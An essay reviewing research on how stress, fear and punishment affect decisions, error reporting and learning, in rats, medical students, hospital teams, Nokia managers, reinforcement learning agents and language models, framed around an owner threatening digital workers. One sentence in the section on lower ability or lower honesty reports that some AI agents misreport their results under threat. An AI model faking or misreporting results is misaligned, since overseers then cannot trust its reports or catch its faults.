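In *Chronic Stress Causes Frontostriatal Reorganization and Affects Decision-Making*, Dias-Ferreira, Sousa and colleagues (2009) tested whether chronic stress makes rats rely on habit. They exposed rats to unpredictable stress and then trained them, along with unstressed rats, to press a lever for food. Both groups learned about equally well, as Amorim (2009) explains in *Stress rewires the brain to make rats creatures of habit*. The researchers then fed the rats before testing them, so that the food was less appealing. The unstressed rats pressed less, but the stressed rats kept pressing.

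In a second test, rats learned to press different levers for different foods, and the researchers then changed the relationship between pressing and food. The stressed rats were again slow to change their behavior. Schwabe and Wolf's volunteers made the mistake from the first test after a few minutes in ice water. *Acute stressor effects on goal-directed action in rats* found that one intense bout of stress could have the same effect on rats.

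The striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions, has an inner part that supports goal-directed choices and an outer part that supports habits. In the stressed rats, the inner part had shrunk and the outer part had grown, which fits their behaviour. Dias Ferreira's doctoral thesis, *Stressing Out Decisions* (2012), describes recordings from these regions while animals learned to press a lever. Activity was similar in stressed and unstressed animals early in training, but shifted towards the habit circuit in the stressed animals as training went on. Chronically stressed animals may therefore still learn what their actions achieve, but stop paying attention to it sooner.

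An owner might like the first result, because the stressed rats kept working for a reward they no longer much wanted, and would have been the better workers if each press had been useful to someone else. The second result is more worrying for an owner, because a worker that doesn't notice when its actions have stopped having the intended effect wastes time. Dias-Ferreira suggests that relying on simple rules could help an animal in an environment it can't control, but harm it in one that demands constant readjustment.

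Stress also seems to distort how animals weigh drawbacks. *Chronic Stress Alters Striosome-Circuit Dynamics, Leading to Aberrant Decision-Making* (2017) found that chronically stressed rodents were much more likely to choose options with large rewards and major drawbacks. A worker with the same tendency might pursue an ambitious solution when an easier one would do.

The rats' habits were apparently reversible. Bownds (2009), in *Chronic stress dials the brain from adaptive to habitual behaviors*, reports that the rats behaved normally again after four weeks without stress. The effect of stress may also be more than a simple loss of flexibility. *CRF Receptor Type 1 Modulates the Nigrostriatal Dopamine Projection* reports that one of the brain's receptors for a stress hormone plays a role in helping rats stay flexible after acute and chronic stress.

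### Medical students before an examination

Liston, McEwen and Casey (2009), in *Psychosocial Stress Reversibly Disrupts Prefrontal Processing and Attentional Control*, designed a human version of the attention task. They tested 20 medical students who had spent four weeks preparing for a major examination, and 20 less stressed people of similar age, sex and occupation. Each person saw two circles of red or green stripes moving up or down. The letter C told them to choose the red circle, and M the one moving upwards. The researchers measured how much more slowly people responded when they had just been following the other rule.

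This delay was longer in the stressed students. Based on the researchers' statistics, the difference was about 0.66 standard deviations, but with so few people the true difference could be anything from almost zero to about 1.3. Across both groups, people who felt more stressed took longer to shift attention ($r = 0.51$), but stress had no clear relationship with reversals ($r = 0.10$). The rats showed the same pattern. The two groups had slept about the same amount the night before, so lack of sleep that night doesn't explain the result.

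The researchers also scanned participants' brains during the task. In the stressed students, activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the front of the brain, was less coordinated with activity in several other regions that help control attention, and more coordinated with activity in some visual areas. Liston and colleagues suggest that this could be useful in the short term if it helps a person concentrate on one conspicuous thing. Their suggestion is similar to Easterbrook's idea about narrowed attention.

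When 15 of the students came back a month after the examination, they shifted attention as quickly as 15 people from the other group. Most of the differences in brain activity had gone, although part of the lower prefrontal cortex was still less well connected. The recovery makes it less likely that the students had always been slow to shift attention. But the researchers left out students who were still highly stressed, so the result shows what happens when stress goes away, not how often it does. With 15 people in each group, the researchers could also have missed an impairment half as large as the original one.

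Other students under similar pressure have not shown a general decline in mental control. *Reduced Hedonic Valuation of Rewards and Unaffected Cognitive Regulation in Chronic Stress* compared 15 Portuguese medical students, one to three months before their licensing exam, with 14 students who had no such exam. The stressed students valued rewards less, but their ability to regulate their responses was unaffected. If stress makes rewards less attractive, an owner's threats might also make rewards less effective at motivating his workers. However, the groups were very small and differed in age.

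An examination is a fairly good model of a conditional threat, since students who work harder are less likely to fail, but it is a poor model of a permanent threat because they know when it will end.

### Twins and the order of events

Many studies have found that people with severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a lasting and disabling reaction to trauma, have a smaller hippocampus than other people. Trauma may have shrunk it, as the results in rats suggest, but people born with a small hippocampus might also be more likely to develop PTSD after a trauma.

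*Smaller hippocampal volume predicts pathologic vulnerability to psychological trauma* (Gilbertson, Shenton and colleagues, 2002) distinguished between these explanations by studying 40 pairs of identical male twins. One brother in each pair had fought in Vietnam and the other had not seen combat. If trauma shrinks the hippocampus, veterans with PTSD should have a smaller one than their brothers, but if a small hippocampus precedes the trauma, both brothers should have one. The table gives the average hippocampal volume in millilitres.

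| Pairs | Veteran | Twin without combat experience |
|---|---|---|
| Veteran had severe PTSD (12 pairs) | 6.66 | 6.75 |
| Veteran never had PTSD (23 pairs) | 7.41 | 7.25 |

Veterans with severe PTSD had a hippocampus about 10 percent smaller than that of veterans without PTSD, but nearly the same size as their own brothers'. Among the 17 veterans with PTSD, those with worse symptoms tended to have brothers with a smaller hippocampus ($r = -0.70$), even though the brothers had never been in combat. Alcohol and depression could not easily explain this, because they were much more common in the veterans with PTSD than in their brothers.

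This is good evidence that a small hippocampus can precede trauma, but much weaker evidence that trauma does no damage. With only twelve pairs in the severe group, the results are consistent with combat shrinking the hippocampus by up to 9 percent. The difference between the groups also disappeared when Gilbertson and colleagues included veterans with milder PTSD. *The relationship between Hippocampal asymmetry and working memory processing in combat-related PTSD*, another study of identical twins, treats both inherited vulnerability and damage from trauma as playing a part.

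Researchers can also scan people before a period of stress. Cobb, Rubin and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal volume and volume asymmetry prospectively predict PTSD symptom emergence*, scanned 107 American soldiers before they went to Iraq and found that the size of the hippocampus predicted who would develop PTSD symptoms there. *Neural responses to acute stress predict chronic stress perception in daily life* followed candidates for a German-style state law examination over 13 months. Among the 61 candidates scanned at the start, the responses of the hippocampus, amygdala and prefrontal cortex to a brief stressor were associated with changes in how stressed they felt over the following year.

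Brain size and brain activity don't measure how well someone works. But these studies give a reason to distrust any comparison between stressed and unstressed people that begins after the stress does, because some of the difference may have existed beforehand.

### Burnout and mental performance

Burnout is a state of exhaustion that usually follows prolonged stress at work, and doctors treat the worst cases as an illness. *Cognitive function in clinical burnout* (Gavelin, Domellöf and colleagues, 2022) combined 17 studies that compared 730 patients with 649 healthy people. The patients did worse on tests of mental ability, including memory for events.

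*Objective cognitive functioning in patients with stress-related disorders* tested patients with exhaustion disorder, a Swedish diagnosis similar to clinical burnout, or adjustment disorder, which is severe distress after a stressful event. They were impaired in attention and speed, executive functions, and memory. The effects were small to moderate, which by convention means about 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the average patient would do better than 31 to 42 percent of healthy people. The largest impairments were on the Stroop task and in recalling a list of words after a delay.

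The severity of burnout symptoms was related to scores on only one of the seven tests, in which patients with worse symptoms produced fewer words beginning with a given letter ($r = -0.19$). If burnout directly damaged thinking, one would expect a stronger relationship, although this is harder to detect when everyone in the sample is ill. Patients' complaints about their memory were also only weakly related to how well they learned the list ($r = -0.21$) and recalled it ($r = -0.14$).

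Burned-out people who are still at work often perform normally. *Burnout and Cognitive Performance* describes a study of psychiatric nurses that found no relationship between burnout and mental performance, and another in which employees with more burnout had better verbal working memory and higher general intelligence. This may be because ambitious, able people take on too much, or because people with good executive functions can keep working for longer while exhausted.

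In *Cognitive Functioning in non-clinical Burnout*, Koutsimani and Montgomery point out that employees who find it hard to concentrate or manage their time may be more likely to burn out in the first place, and that burnout may then make these difficulties worse. Most research on burnout can't separate cause from effect because it tests people only once, so they tested employees three times to try to do so.

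According to Umeå University's *Too stressed to think*, people with exhaustion disorder often report cognitive problems several years after treatment, much longer than the difficulties lasted in the medical students or the rats. Complaints and test scores match poorly, so these reports don't establish that the impairment itself lasts for years. Stress-related illness is also one of the main reasons for sick leave, and an employee who can't work at all costs an employer far more than one who recalls slightly fewer words on a memory test.

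## Workplace studies of fear and error reporting

A frightened employee may think clearly and still harm her employer by hiding a mistake. A programmer often knows about a weakness in her code months before anyone else could find it. If admitting it would get her punished, she has a reason to say nothing. Complex work produces much more of this private knowledge than loading boxes does, because the person doing complex work is often the only one who knows which checks she skipped or which results she doubts.

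### When a worker would admit a mistake

Suppose a worker can admit a mistake and receive punishment $A$, or hide it and receive punishment $H$ if anyone finds out, which happens with probability $q$. If she cares only about the punishment she can expect, she admits the mistake when

$$A < qH$$

On an assembly line with good inspection, $q$ might be 0.9. In programming it might be 0.1, and a worker will then admit a mistake only if the punishment for admitting it is less than a tenth of the punishment for a hidden one. Doubling both punishments doesn't change the worker's choice, so harsh punishment need not make workers dishonest if admitted mistakes are punished lightly. But if an owner punishes every mistake equally, however he learns of it, $A$ equals $H$ and workers gain nothing by admitting their mistakes.

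The owner could instead punish concealment very severely. But a mistake the worker hid looks much like one she never noticed, so he would sometimes inflict the worst punishment on honest workers. The slave owners Dari-Mattiacci describes similarly risked punishing diligent slaves.

### Drug errors in eight hospital units

The best-known evidence that fear keeps people from reporting mistakes comes from Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). The study was designed to test a different idea, that well-led hospital units would make fewer drug errors, as Edmondson expected. Over six months, medical investigators searched patients' charts in eight units of two teaching hospitals, visited the units daily and collected confidential reports from staff. They counted errors that had harmed patients or could have, and found between 2.3 and 23.7 per thousand patient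 days. Edmondson also sent a questionnaire about leadership and teamwork to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied.

The units with better-rated leaders had more recorded errors. The correlation between recorded errors and ratings of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74. Sicker patients did not explain the difference. Unpreventable harmful reactions to drugs were not related to leadership.

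Edmondson suspected that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report their errors. If so, leadership should correlate more strongly with errors that became known only because someone volunteered them than with other errors, and the correlations fit this prediction.

| How the error came to light | Correlation with coaching | Correlation with clear direction from the manager |
|---|---|---|
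| Any method | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Voluntary report only | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Chart review as well | 0.31 (not significant) | 0.41 (not significant) |

A second researcher, who had not seen the error counts or the questionnaires, watched and interviewed staff in each unit and ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error counts, except in one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager had made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine reports that managers in the more open units discussed their own mistakes with staff.

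The study can't show how many errors each unit made. If an open unit made 10 errors and reported 9, while a fearful one made 20 and reported 5, the fearful unit would look almost twice as safe despite making twice as many errors. Edmondson acknowledged that her data couldn't separate actual errors from detected ones, and the chart reviews gave no sign that open units made fewer errors. The study also covered only eight units, so a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value near zero, and the differences between the rows of the table could be due to chance.

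### Psychological safety in 51 work teams

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, called this kind of openness psychological safety and measured it in a larger sample. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can take risks with one another, such as admitting an error or disagreeing, without being embarrassed, rejected or punished. Her questionnaire asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team."

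For "Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams" (1999), Amy Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an American furniture manufacturer, including sales, production and product development teams. Members described their team's learning behaviour, meaning asking for feedback, discussing errors and trying new methods. Managers who received each team's work rated the team separately, so some of the results did not depend on the teams' opinions of themselves.

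Psychological safety correlated at 0.80 with team members' reports of learning behaviour, at 0.60 with outsiders' reports of it, and at 0.47 with outsiders' ratings of performance. Once Edmondson controlled for learning behaviour, psychological safety no longer significantly predicted performance. This fits her theory that safety helps a team by allowing it to learn.

A survey at one point in time can show that feeling safe and performing well go together, but not which came first. Members of a successful team have fewer failures to blame on each other, so good performance could make a team feel safe. Outsiders' ratings of learning and performance had a correlation of 0.81, which suggests that they were mostly recording a general impression of the team.

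### The 2017 meta-analysis

*Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. The table gives average correlations with psychological safety, adjusted for the unreliability of the questionnaires.

| Outcome | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Sharing information | 0.52 | 0.50 |
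| Task performance | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Creativity | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The strong links with sharing information and learning are what we would expect if fear makes people keep things to themselves. The evidence on performance is weaker than it looks. In studies of individuals, the correlation was 0.40 when someone rated their performance but only 0.07 when researchers used an objective measure, such as a course result. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.07 means that about 52 percent of people who feel safer than average also perform better than average. Published studies of individuals found a correlation of 0.54, and unpublished ones 0.19. Neither difference was significant in studies of groups.

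Different people rated the two variables in only 13 percent of the correlations. When one person rates both, a cheerful mood or a grudge can affect both answers. Frazier and colleagues found that correlations were 27 percent higher when the same person gave both ratings at the same time than when different people gave them at different times. The links were still present in studies that used different raters at different times.

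Researchers also rarely observe what people do. *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* covers 217 studies, all of which relied on people's own reports. Fewer than 5 percent involved military or similar organisations, where superiors can punish far more severely than an office manager. An owner threatening digital workers with pain would be well outside the range of situations these studies cover.

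### Abusive bosses

Abusive supervision is closer to the way people worry digital workers might be treated. It means persistent hostility from a boss, such as ridiculing or shouting at subordinates, but not physical violence. In a 2013 meta-analysis of destructive leadership, a broader category, Birgit Schyns and Jan Schilling found that people under such leaders performed worse and had worse attitudes to the leader. They also found a fairly strong link with counterproductive behaviour, which includes theft, sabotage and deliberately slow work.

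Deliberately slow work also hides information, because it conceals how much the worker could do. It differs from making or hiding errors out of fear, since the worker may be angry rather than afraid. But most of these studies rely on employees' descriptions of their own bosses. People who dislike their jobs may describe the same boss more harshly, and a boss may lose his temper most often with people who were already performing badly.

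### Fear among managers at Nokia

At the end of 2007, Nokia made half of the smartphones sold worldwide and Apple about 5 percent. By late 2010, Nokia still had no phone to match the iPhone, and it soon stopped developing its own smartphone software. Vuori and Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, interviewed people involved and concluded that fear had contributed to Nokia's failure.

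Top managers at Nokia were afraid of competitors and shareholders. They put pressure on middle managers without telling them how serious the threat was. Middle managers were more afraid of their superiors and of one another, so they passed on less of the bad news. As a result, top managers overestimated what Nokia's software could do and neglected the long-term investment it needed. Paul Writer quotes an interviewee who recalled that colleagues openly discussed whether there was any point in telling top managers about problems. People also feared being demoted if they delivered bad news or seemed unambitious.

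This case suggests that an owner's fear can distort information before any worker hides anything. An owner who fears competitors may set impossible targets and prefer to believe workers who claim they can meet them.

Interviews like these can reveal motives, and they are good evidence that some people kept quiet on purpose, but they are poor evidence of how much the silence harmed Nokia. Everyone knew by then that Nokia had lost, and middle managers could excuse themselves by blaming a climate of fear. Vuori and Huy chose Nokia because it was an extreme case, and they had no equally fearful company that succeeded to compare it with. Apple had been developing its operating system for years, while developers found Nokia's difficult to work with, so Nokia might have lost even if everyone had been honest.

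### Removing punishment for reported errors

A stronger test is to change the consequences of reporting and see whether people report more. In 2001, Denmark passed a law that protected air traffic controllers from punishment for incidents they reported promptly, while failing to report an incident remained punishable. In the inequality above, the law reduced $A$ to nearly zero but left $H$ in place. According to Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, reports rose from about 15 in the year before the change to more than 900 in the year after. Reports of aircraft coming too close to each other rose much less, from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50.

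Controllers can't have become 60 times more careless in a year, so nearly all of the increase must reflect a greater willingness to report. Naviair had also introduced a new reporting system and encouraged people to use it, which may account for part of the rise. The figures show that managers had previously been unaware of most of the incidents they might have learned from, but they don't show that flying became safer.

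Hannes Leroy and his colleagues studied 54 nursing teams in Belgian hospitals. According to Infection Control Today, they first asked nurses whether their head nurses acted on what they themselves said about safety, then examined error reporting six months later. Nurses were more likely to report errors when they felt safe admitting them to their supervisors (Pecci, 2012). The delay makes the study more informative than most surveys because the reports are less likely to have produced the feeling of safety, but nobody assigned head nurses to teams at random.

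More recent surveys have the same limitation. Munn, Lynn and Knafl (2023) surveyed more than 650 nurses and nurse managers for *A study of error reporting by nurses* and concluded that psychological safety and leaders who invite contributions are important for speaking up. Prothero, Huefner and Sorhus (2024) found in *Nurse leader attitudes and beliefs regarding medical errors* that 304 nurse leaders had positive attitudes to error reporting. The second survey provides little evidence of what nurses do, because a leader can sincerely want reports and still frighten the people who would have to make them.

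Reporting an error is also useless if nobody acts on the report. When AAMC asked Edmondson whether the freedom to report errors leads to fewer errors, she said it does eventually, "but not all by itself".

### Angry half-time speeches

Not all the evidence favours gentle leaders. *Leadership in the Locker Room* (Staw, DeCelles and de Goey, 2019) analysed recordings of 304 half-time talks by the coaches of 23 American high school and college basketball teams. Raters scored how unpleasant each coach sounded from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared these scores with the team's second-half performance.

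Teams generally did better after more unpleasant talks. Each extra point on the unpleasantness scale was associated with about 7 more game points relative to the opponent at the lower end of the scale, and about 24 fewer at the upper end. Performance peaked at an estimated 4.11, almost four standard deviations above the average talk's score of 1.88, so very few coaches were harsh enough to show what happens beyond the peak. The rise and the fall were also not significant when the researchers measured the slope one standard deviation below and above the average.

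The coach's anger may not cause all of the apparent benefit. Coaches probably get angriest when a good team is playing badly, and such a team tends to recover whatever anyone says to it. Staw and colleagues allowed for the half-time score and both teams' records that season, but these don't capture everything a coach may know, such as that his best player has just had an unusually poor half. They ran a follow-up experiment to address such doubts, and its results suggest that people try hardest when a leader is moderately unpleasant.

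Even if the effect is real, basketball is a favourable setting for anger. Performance depends heavily on effort, and the coach can see nearly every mistake, so players gain little by trying to hide one. A manager who shouts at programmers may get more effort but hear about fewer bugs. An angry talk is also rarer and milder than a permanent threat. One of the researchers, Peter de Goey, told DW that a business leader could sometimes express frustration before a deadline, but should be careful not to do it every time.

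Earlier experiments by Gerben van Kleef and colleagues found that the effect of a leader's anger depends on the team. Teams whose members had a strong desire to understand their situation did better under an angry leader than under a happy one. Such people may take anger as a sign that their work isn't good enough. If so, a calm leader who explained what was wrong might achieve the same result.

### Safety in routine work

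Discussing errors and trying new methods takes time. In her 1999 paper, Edmondson acknowledged that this could make a team less efficient if its work was highly repetitive and needed little improvement. Liat Eldor, Michal Hodor and Peter Cappelli reported in 2023 that performance in routine jobs improved as psychological safety rose from low to moderate levels, but declined when it was very high. The decline was smaller where team members held one another accountable for results.

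This gives an owner a reason not to encourage endless experimentation among workers who process invoices. But workers with very low psychological safety also did worse than those with a moderate amount, so the owner has little reason to frighten them. A team can also hold its members accountable to a standard without punishing anyone who admits to missing it, and workers with a strong prevention focus may hold themselves to the standard anyway.

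### Lower ability or lower honesty

Suppose two frightened teams each deliver software with the same serious fault. In the first team, anxiety impaired everyone's ability to notice it. In the second, a programmer noticed it in the first week but was too afraid to report it. A customer would rate the two teams equally badly, and they would also score equally badly in most of the studies that Frazier and colleagues combined.

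A few studies point more clearly to an effect on either honesty or performance. The Danish controllers' ability could hardly have changed much in a year, so their reports show an effect on honesty. In experiments that Christine Porath and Amir Erez published in 2007, people who had been treated rudely solved fewer anagrams and thought of fewer uses for a brick. They had no mistakes to hide, so the rudeness must have affected their thinking or effort, but rudeness is very different from fear.

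If fear only made workers dishonest, an owner could keep the threats and check their work more closely, or perhaps read a digital worker's memory. But closer monitoring would not help a worker who was too frightened to notice a fault. Caplan's scheme of threatening copies that fall short of a record is vulnerable to dishonesty because a copy that can't match the record has a strong reason to fake its results, much as some AI agents misreport theirs under threat. A faked result could become the next record if nobody detected it.

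The two effects can also reinforce each other. A team that never hears about its members' mistakes keeps repeating them, so dishonesty gradually lowers the team's ability. Someone who has to remember what she has concealed, and from whom, has less working memory left for her job. To measure the effects separately, researchers could plant known faults in people's work, threaten a randomly chosen group of those people, and record how many faults each person noticed and how many she reported.

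## Punishment in reinforcement learning agents

Punishing a rat or a person in an experiment may frighten them, but it also discourages them from trying things they could have learned from. Reinforcement learning lets researchers study the second effect separately. Programmers use numerical rewards and penalties to train an agent, a program that chooses actions. Nobody has shown that such agents feel fear, and researchers can rerun the same agent with a different penalty.

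### Reward, value and exploration

Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019), in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the basic problem. An agent acts in an environment that it doesn't fully understand and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Its rule for choosing actions is called a policy. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows its policy:

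$$V = E\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the next reward, $r_1$ is the one after that, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps after $r_0$ adds 8.1 to the value.

The agent has to estimate the value of each action from experience. A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, so it never finds out if it has underestimated another action. Most agents therefore explore, meaning they sometimes take an action with a lower estimate to learn about it.

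### Why the sign of a reward is arbitrary

Suppose a designer multiplies every reward by a positive number $a$ and then adds a constant $b$. If the task never ends, every value changes in the same way:

$$V' = aV + \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

The last term is the sum $b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots$. It is the same for every policy, so the best policy stays the best. For example, if rewards range from 0 to 10 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.9, subtracting 10 from every reward lowers every policy's value by 100. The agent then never receives a positive reward, but two policies that were worth 60 and 40 are now worth −40 and −60, so the agent should still choose the first.

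Subtracting a constant from every step's reward can change the agent's best choice if the agent can end the task early. Suppose it can finish a job in ten steps for a total reward of 5, or quit in one step for a reward of 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every step's reward, finishing earns −5 and quitting earns −1 (ignoring discounting), so the agent does better to quit.

The starting estimates also matter because they affect which actions the agent tries. Suppose two actions always give rewards of 5 and 8, and a greedy agent starts with an estimate of 0 for both. If it tries the worse action first, its estimate for that action rises above 0 and it never tries the other. If the designer subtracts 10 from both rewards, the estimate for the first action falls below 0 instead, so the agent tries the second and settles on it. Negative rewards lead to more exploration here because the starting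 estimates are higher than both rewards.

The size of a penalty relative to the rewards can change which policy is best. If a shortcut gains 1 point but causes an accident one time in ten, it is worth taking as long as the penalty for an accident is less than 10 points. Doubling both the gain and the penalty does not change the best choice, but doubling only the penalty from 6 to 12 makes the shortcut a bad idea, so an agent that then avoids it has learned correctly.

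A penalty can also mislead an agent when it is far too small to change the best policy. In a test that Osband and colleagues call "deep sea", an agent moves down a square grid one row at a time, going either left or right. Each move right carries a tiny penalty, but an agent that always moves right wins a prize a hundred times larger than the total penalty. An agent that follows the immediate rewards learns to go left and misses the prize. Only one of the three agents they compared did well, and it was designed to explore efficiently. The penalty is only part of the difficulty, since an agent moving at random in a grid with 20 rows would find the prize about once in a million attempts even without the penalty.

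### The hot stove effect

In 2001, Jerker Denrell and James March described how a learner can permanently abandon a good option after a bad experience. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on any stove lid again, even a cold one.

Suppose a risky option pays +10 or −6 with equal chance, so it is worth 2 on average, and a safe option always pays 0. A greedy learner knows what the safe option pays and starts with an estimate of 1 for the risky one. After each try, it moves its estimate halfway towards the result:

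$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + 0.5 \times (\text{result} - \text{old estimate})$$

If the first result is a loss, the new estimate is 1 + 0.5 × (−6 − 1) = −2.5. The safe option now looks better, so the learner never tries the risky one again and can't correct the estimate.

| Results so far | Estimate of the risky option | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | −2.5 | Safe |
| Win, loss | −0.25 | Safe |
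| Win, win | 7.75 | Risky |
| Win, win, loss | 0.875 | Risky |

Half of these learners abandon the better option after one try, and three quarters have abandoned it after two. Two losses in a row always push its estimated value below zero, so any learner that continues long enough eventually abandons it.

The effect doesn't require negative payoffs. If we add 6 to every payoff and to the starting estimate, the risky option pays 16 or 0, the safe one pays 6, and a payoff of 0 lowers the estimate from 7 to 3.5. Because 3.5 is less than 6, the learner still switches to the safe option, even though it has received no penalty.

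The underlying problem is that the learner stops choosing options it underestimates, so it stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake. It does correct overestimates, because it keeps choosing those options and sees the results. Solomon and Wynne's dogs similarly always jumped too early to discover that the shocks had stopped.

Occasional exploration helps a learner correct an overly low estimate. A learner that chooses at random one time in ten would retry the risky option about once in every twenty choices, and a single win would raise its estimate from −2.5 to 3.75. An owner with many copies of a digital worker could also pool their results, so that wins by some copies would correct the overly low estimates of those that lost.

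### Penalties for entering water

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in a more complicated task. The agent had to cross a small grid island to reach a goal. Entering the water brought a penalty and ended the attempt, and only the goal brought a reward. The researchers used four maps so that the agent couldn't just memorise a route.

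The agent explored at first, but soon gave nearly every cell a low value, including cells far from the water. It then moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the attempt ended after 100 steps. It could not stay still, so this pacing was the closest it could get to doing nothing, similar to how some punished animals stop responding. It rarely entered the water but often failed to reach the goal.

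Penalising the agent for wasting time could make it more likely to enter the water. If the penalty were 0.1 for each step and 5 for entering the water, an agent that couldn't find the goal would lose 10 by wandering for 100 steps, but only a little over 5 by going straight into the water.

Mani and colleagues instead kept the penalty and told the agent how far each cell was from the nearest water. The agent then learned low values for cells beside the water and high values for safe ones, explored more of the island and found the best policy. The penalty had been harmful because the agent couldn't tell where it applied. Rats seem to benefit from similar knowledge, since they show less fear once they learn which action brings a shock.

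Designers of real systems usually can't supply a map of the dangers. Mani and colleagues therefore trained a second network on the agent's own experience to predict how many steps away a failure was, and gave these predictions to the agent. They tested this with several learning methods and tasks. In a driving simulation, it raised one method's success rate from 9 to 47 percent and lowered the total collision score during training from 2,715 to 1,997. The success rate varied widely between runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The predictions cover only the near future, so the agent would get no warning before entering a long one-way track that ends in failure.

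In another task, a simulated hand had to turn a pen without dropping it. The researchers used a method that limits how often the agent may fail instead of subtracting points. When the limit was roughly one dropped pen in a hundred attempts, the agent learned nothing about the task and didn't move, which reliably avoided drops but didn't turn the pen.

Mani and colleagues attribute these failures partly to the lasting influence of early experience. However, when they periodically reset the agent on the island to weaken that influence, it failed much more often during training and performed little better. The resets removed the effects of early penalties, but also some of what the agent had learned about the water.

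### Proofs that caution can be cheap

Theoretical work gives a more favourable picture of caution. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) considered an agent that already has a satisfactory policy, called the baseline. At every point, the agent's expected total reward must be at least a set fraction of what the baseline would have received. Suppose the fraction is 90 percent and the baseline receives a reward of 10 a day. After following it for 18 days, the agent has received 180 and can spend two days on experiments that yield nothing, because 180 is 90 percent of the 200 the baseline would have received in 20 days.

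Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm plans optimistically, assuming that actions it knows little about will turn out well. It carries out the plan only if a cautious estimate shows that its total reward won't fall too far below that of a baseline policy. Otherwise it follows the baseline, which also provides useful data. They conclude that this caution doesn't hinder learning, as measured by regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with the best policy.

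Harm can be low on average but still severe in individual cases. A hospital would not want an algorithm to treat 18 patients well and then experiment freely on the next two. *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) therefore limits the harm from exploration in each episode, such as one patient's treatment, and updates the baseline as the agent learns.

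Their agent explores until it has used up its allowance for the episode and then returns to the baseline. When it reaches the same situation in a later episode, it resumes exploring from there. It can thus spread a full exploration over several episodes without harming any one patient much. They proved that this increases regret by only a constant factor as the number of episodes grows. But that factor can be large, and an owner might object to waiting ten times as long for a good worker.

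Both proofs assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which rules out permanent disasters. Xu and colleagues also assume that no single exploratory step does too much harm. Neither assumption fits an island where entering the water ends the attempt, or a hand that can't pick up a dropped pen. The algorithms also avoid the hot stove effect by keeping optimistic estimates for what they haven't tried enough. They limit when the agent experiments, whereas Mani and colleagues' agent had pessimistic estimates for the whole island.

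### Training a language model on its mistakes

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that penalties alone can improve a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of a word). They use "negative reinforcement" to mean what psychologists call punishment.

The researchers trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems. Each model attempted each problem eight times, and a checking program gave each answer +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. One version of the training used only the right answers, another used only the wrong ones, and others used both. The researchers then tested each model on new problems, measuring how often it solved them in one attempt and how often at least one of many attempts succeeded (up to 256 for one model and 64 for the other).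 The second measure shows whether the model can still find varied solutions. The table gives the percentages for the model that had 256 attempts on two problem sets, MATH and the much harder AIME 2025.

| Feedback used in training | MATH, one attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, one attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
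| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, by a standard method (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of their weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on penalties made the model much more accurate on its first attempt without reducing the number of problems it could eventually solve. Training only on rewards reduced that number. The AIME figures for 256 attempts are weak evidence because the test has only 30 problems, so the difference between 46.7 and 53.3 percent is two problems.

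Zhu and colleagues explain the result by working out how a penalty changes the model's score for each possible token. If the model chose token $y$ with probability $p_y$, a penalty changes the scores in proportion to

$$-p_y(1-p_y) \text{ for } y, \qquad +p_y\,p_v \text{ for every other token } v$$

Suppose the model gives "6" a probability of 0.5, "7" a probability of 0.3 and "2" a probability of 0.1, and is penalised for wrongly answering "6". The penalty changes the scores of these answers in proportion to −0.25, +0.15 and +0.05, so "7" gains three times as much as "2". This moves the model towards the answer that already had the next highest probability. A reward for a right answer raises that answer's score and lowers the scores of all others, including other good ones.

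This qualifies the earlier point that punishing one of a thousand possible solutions leaves 999. A learner that knows nothing learns little more than that from a punishment. But if it has already ranked the solutions well, ruling out its first choice may be enough to lead it to the right one. Zhu and colleagues describe penalties as refining a model's existing knowledge. They also found that performance declined after hundreds of training steps with penalties alone, but not when they included rewards at a tenth of their normal weight.

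### Why the results differ

Mani and colleagues' agent could avoid penalties by staying near the start, but Zhu and colleagues' model had to respond to every problem and got −1 for any response without the right answer. To avoid one wrong answer, it had to try another, so penalties led it to explore, whereas they had suppressed exploration on the island. The model also began with a great deal of mathematical knowledge, while the agent had to learn everything from its own attempts.

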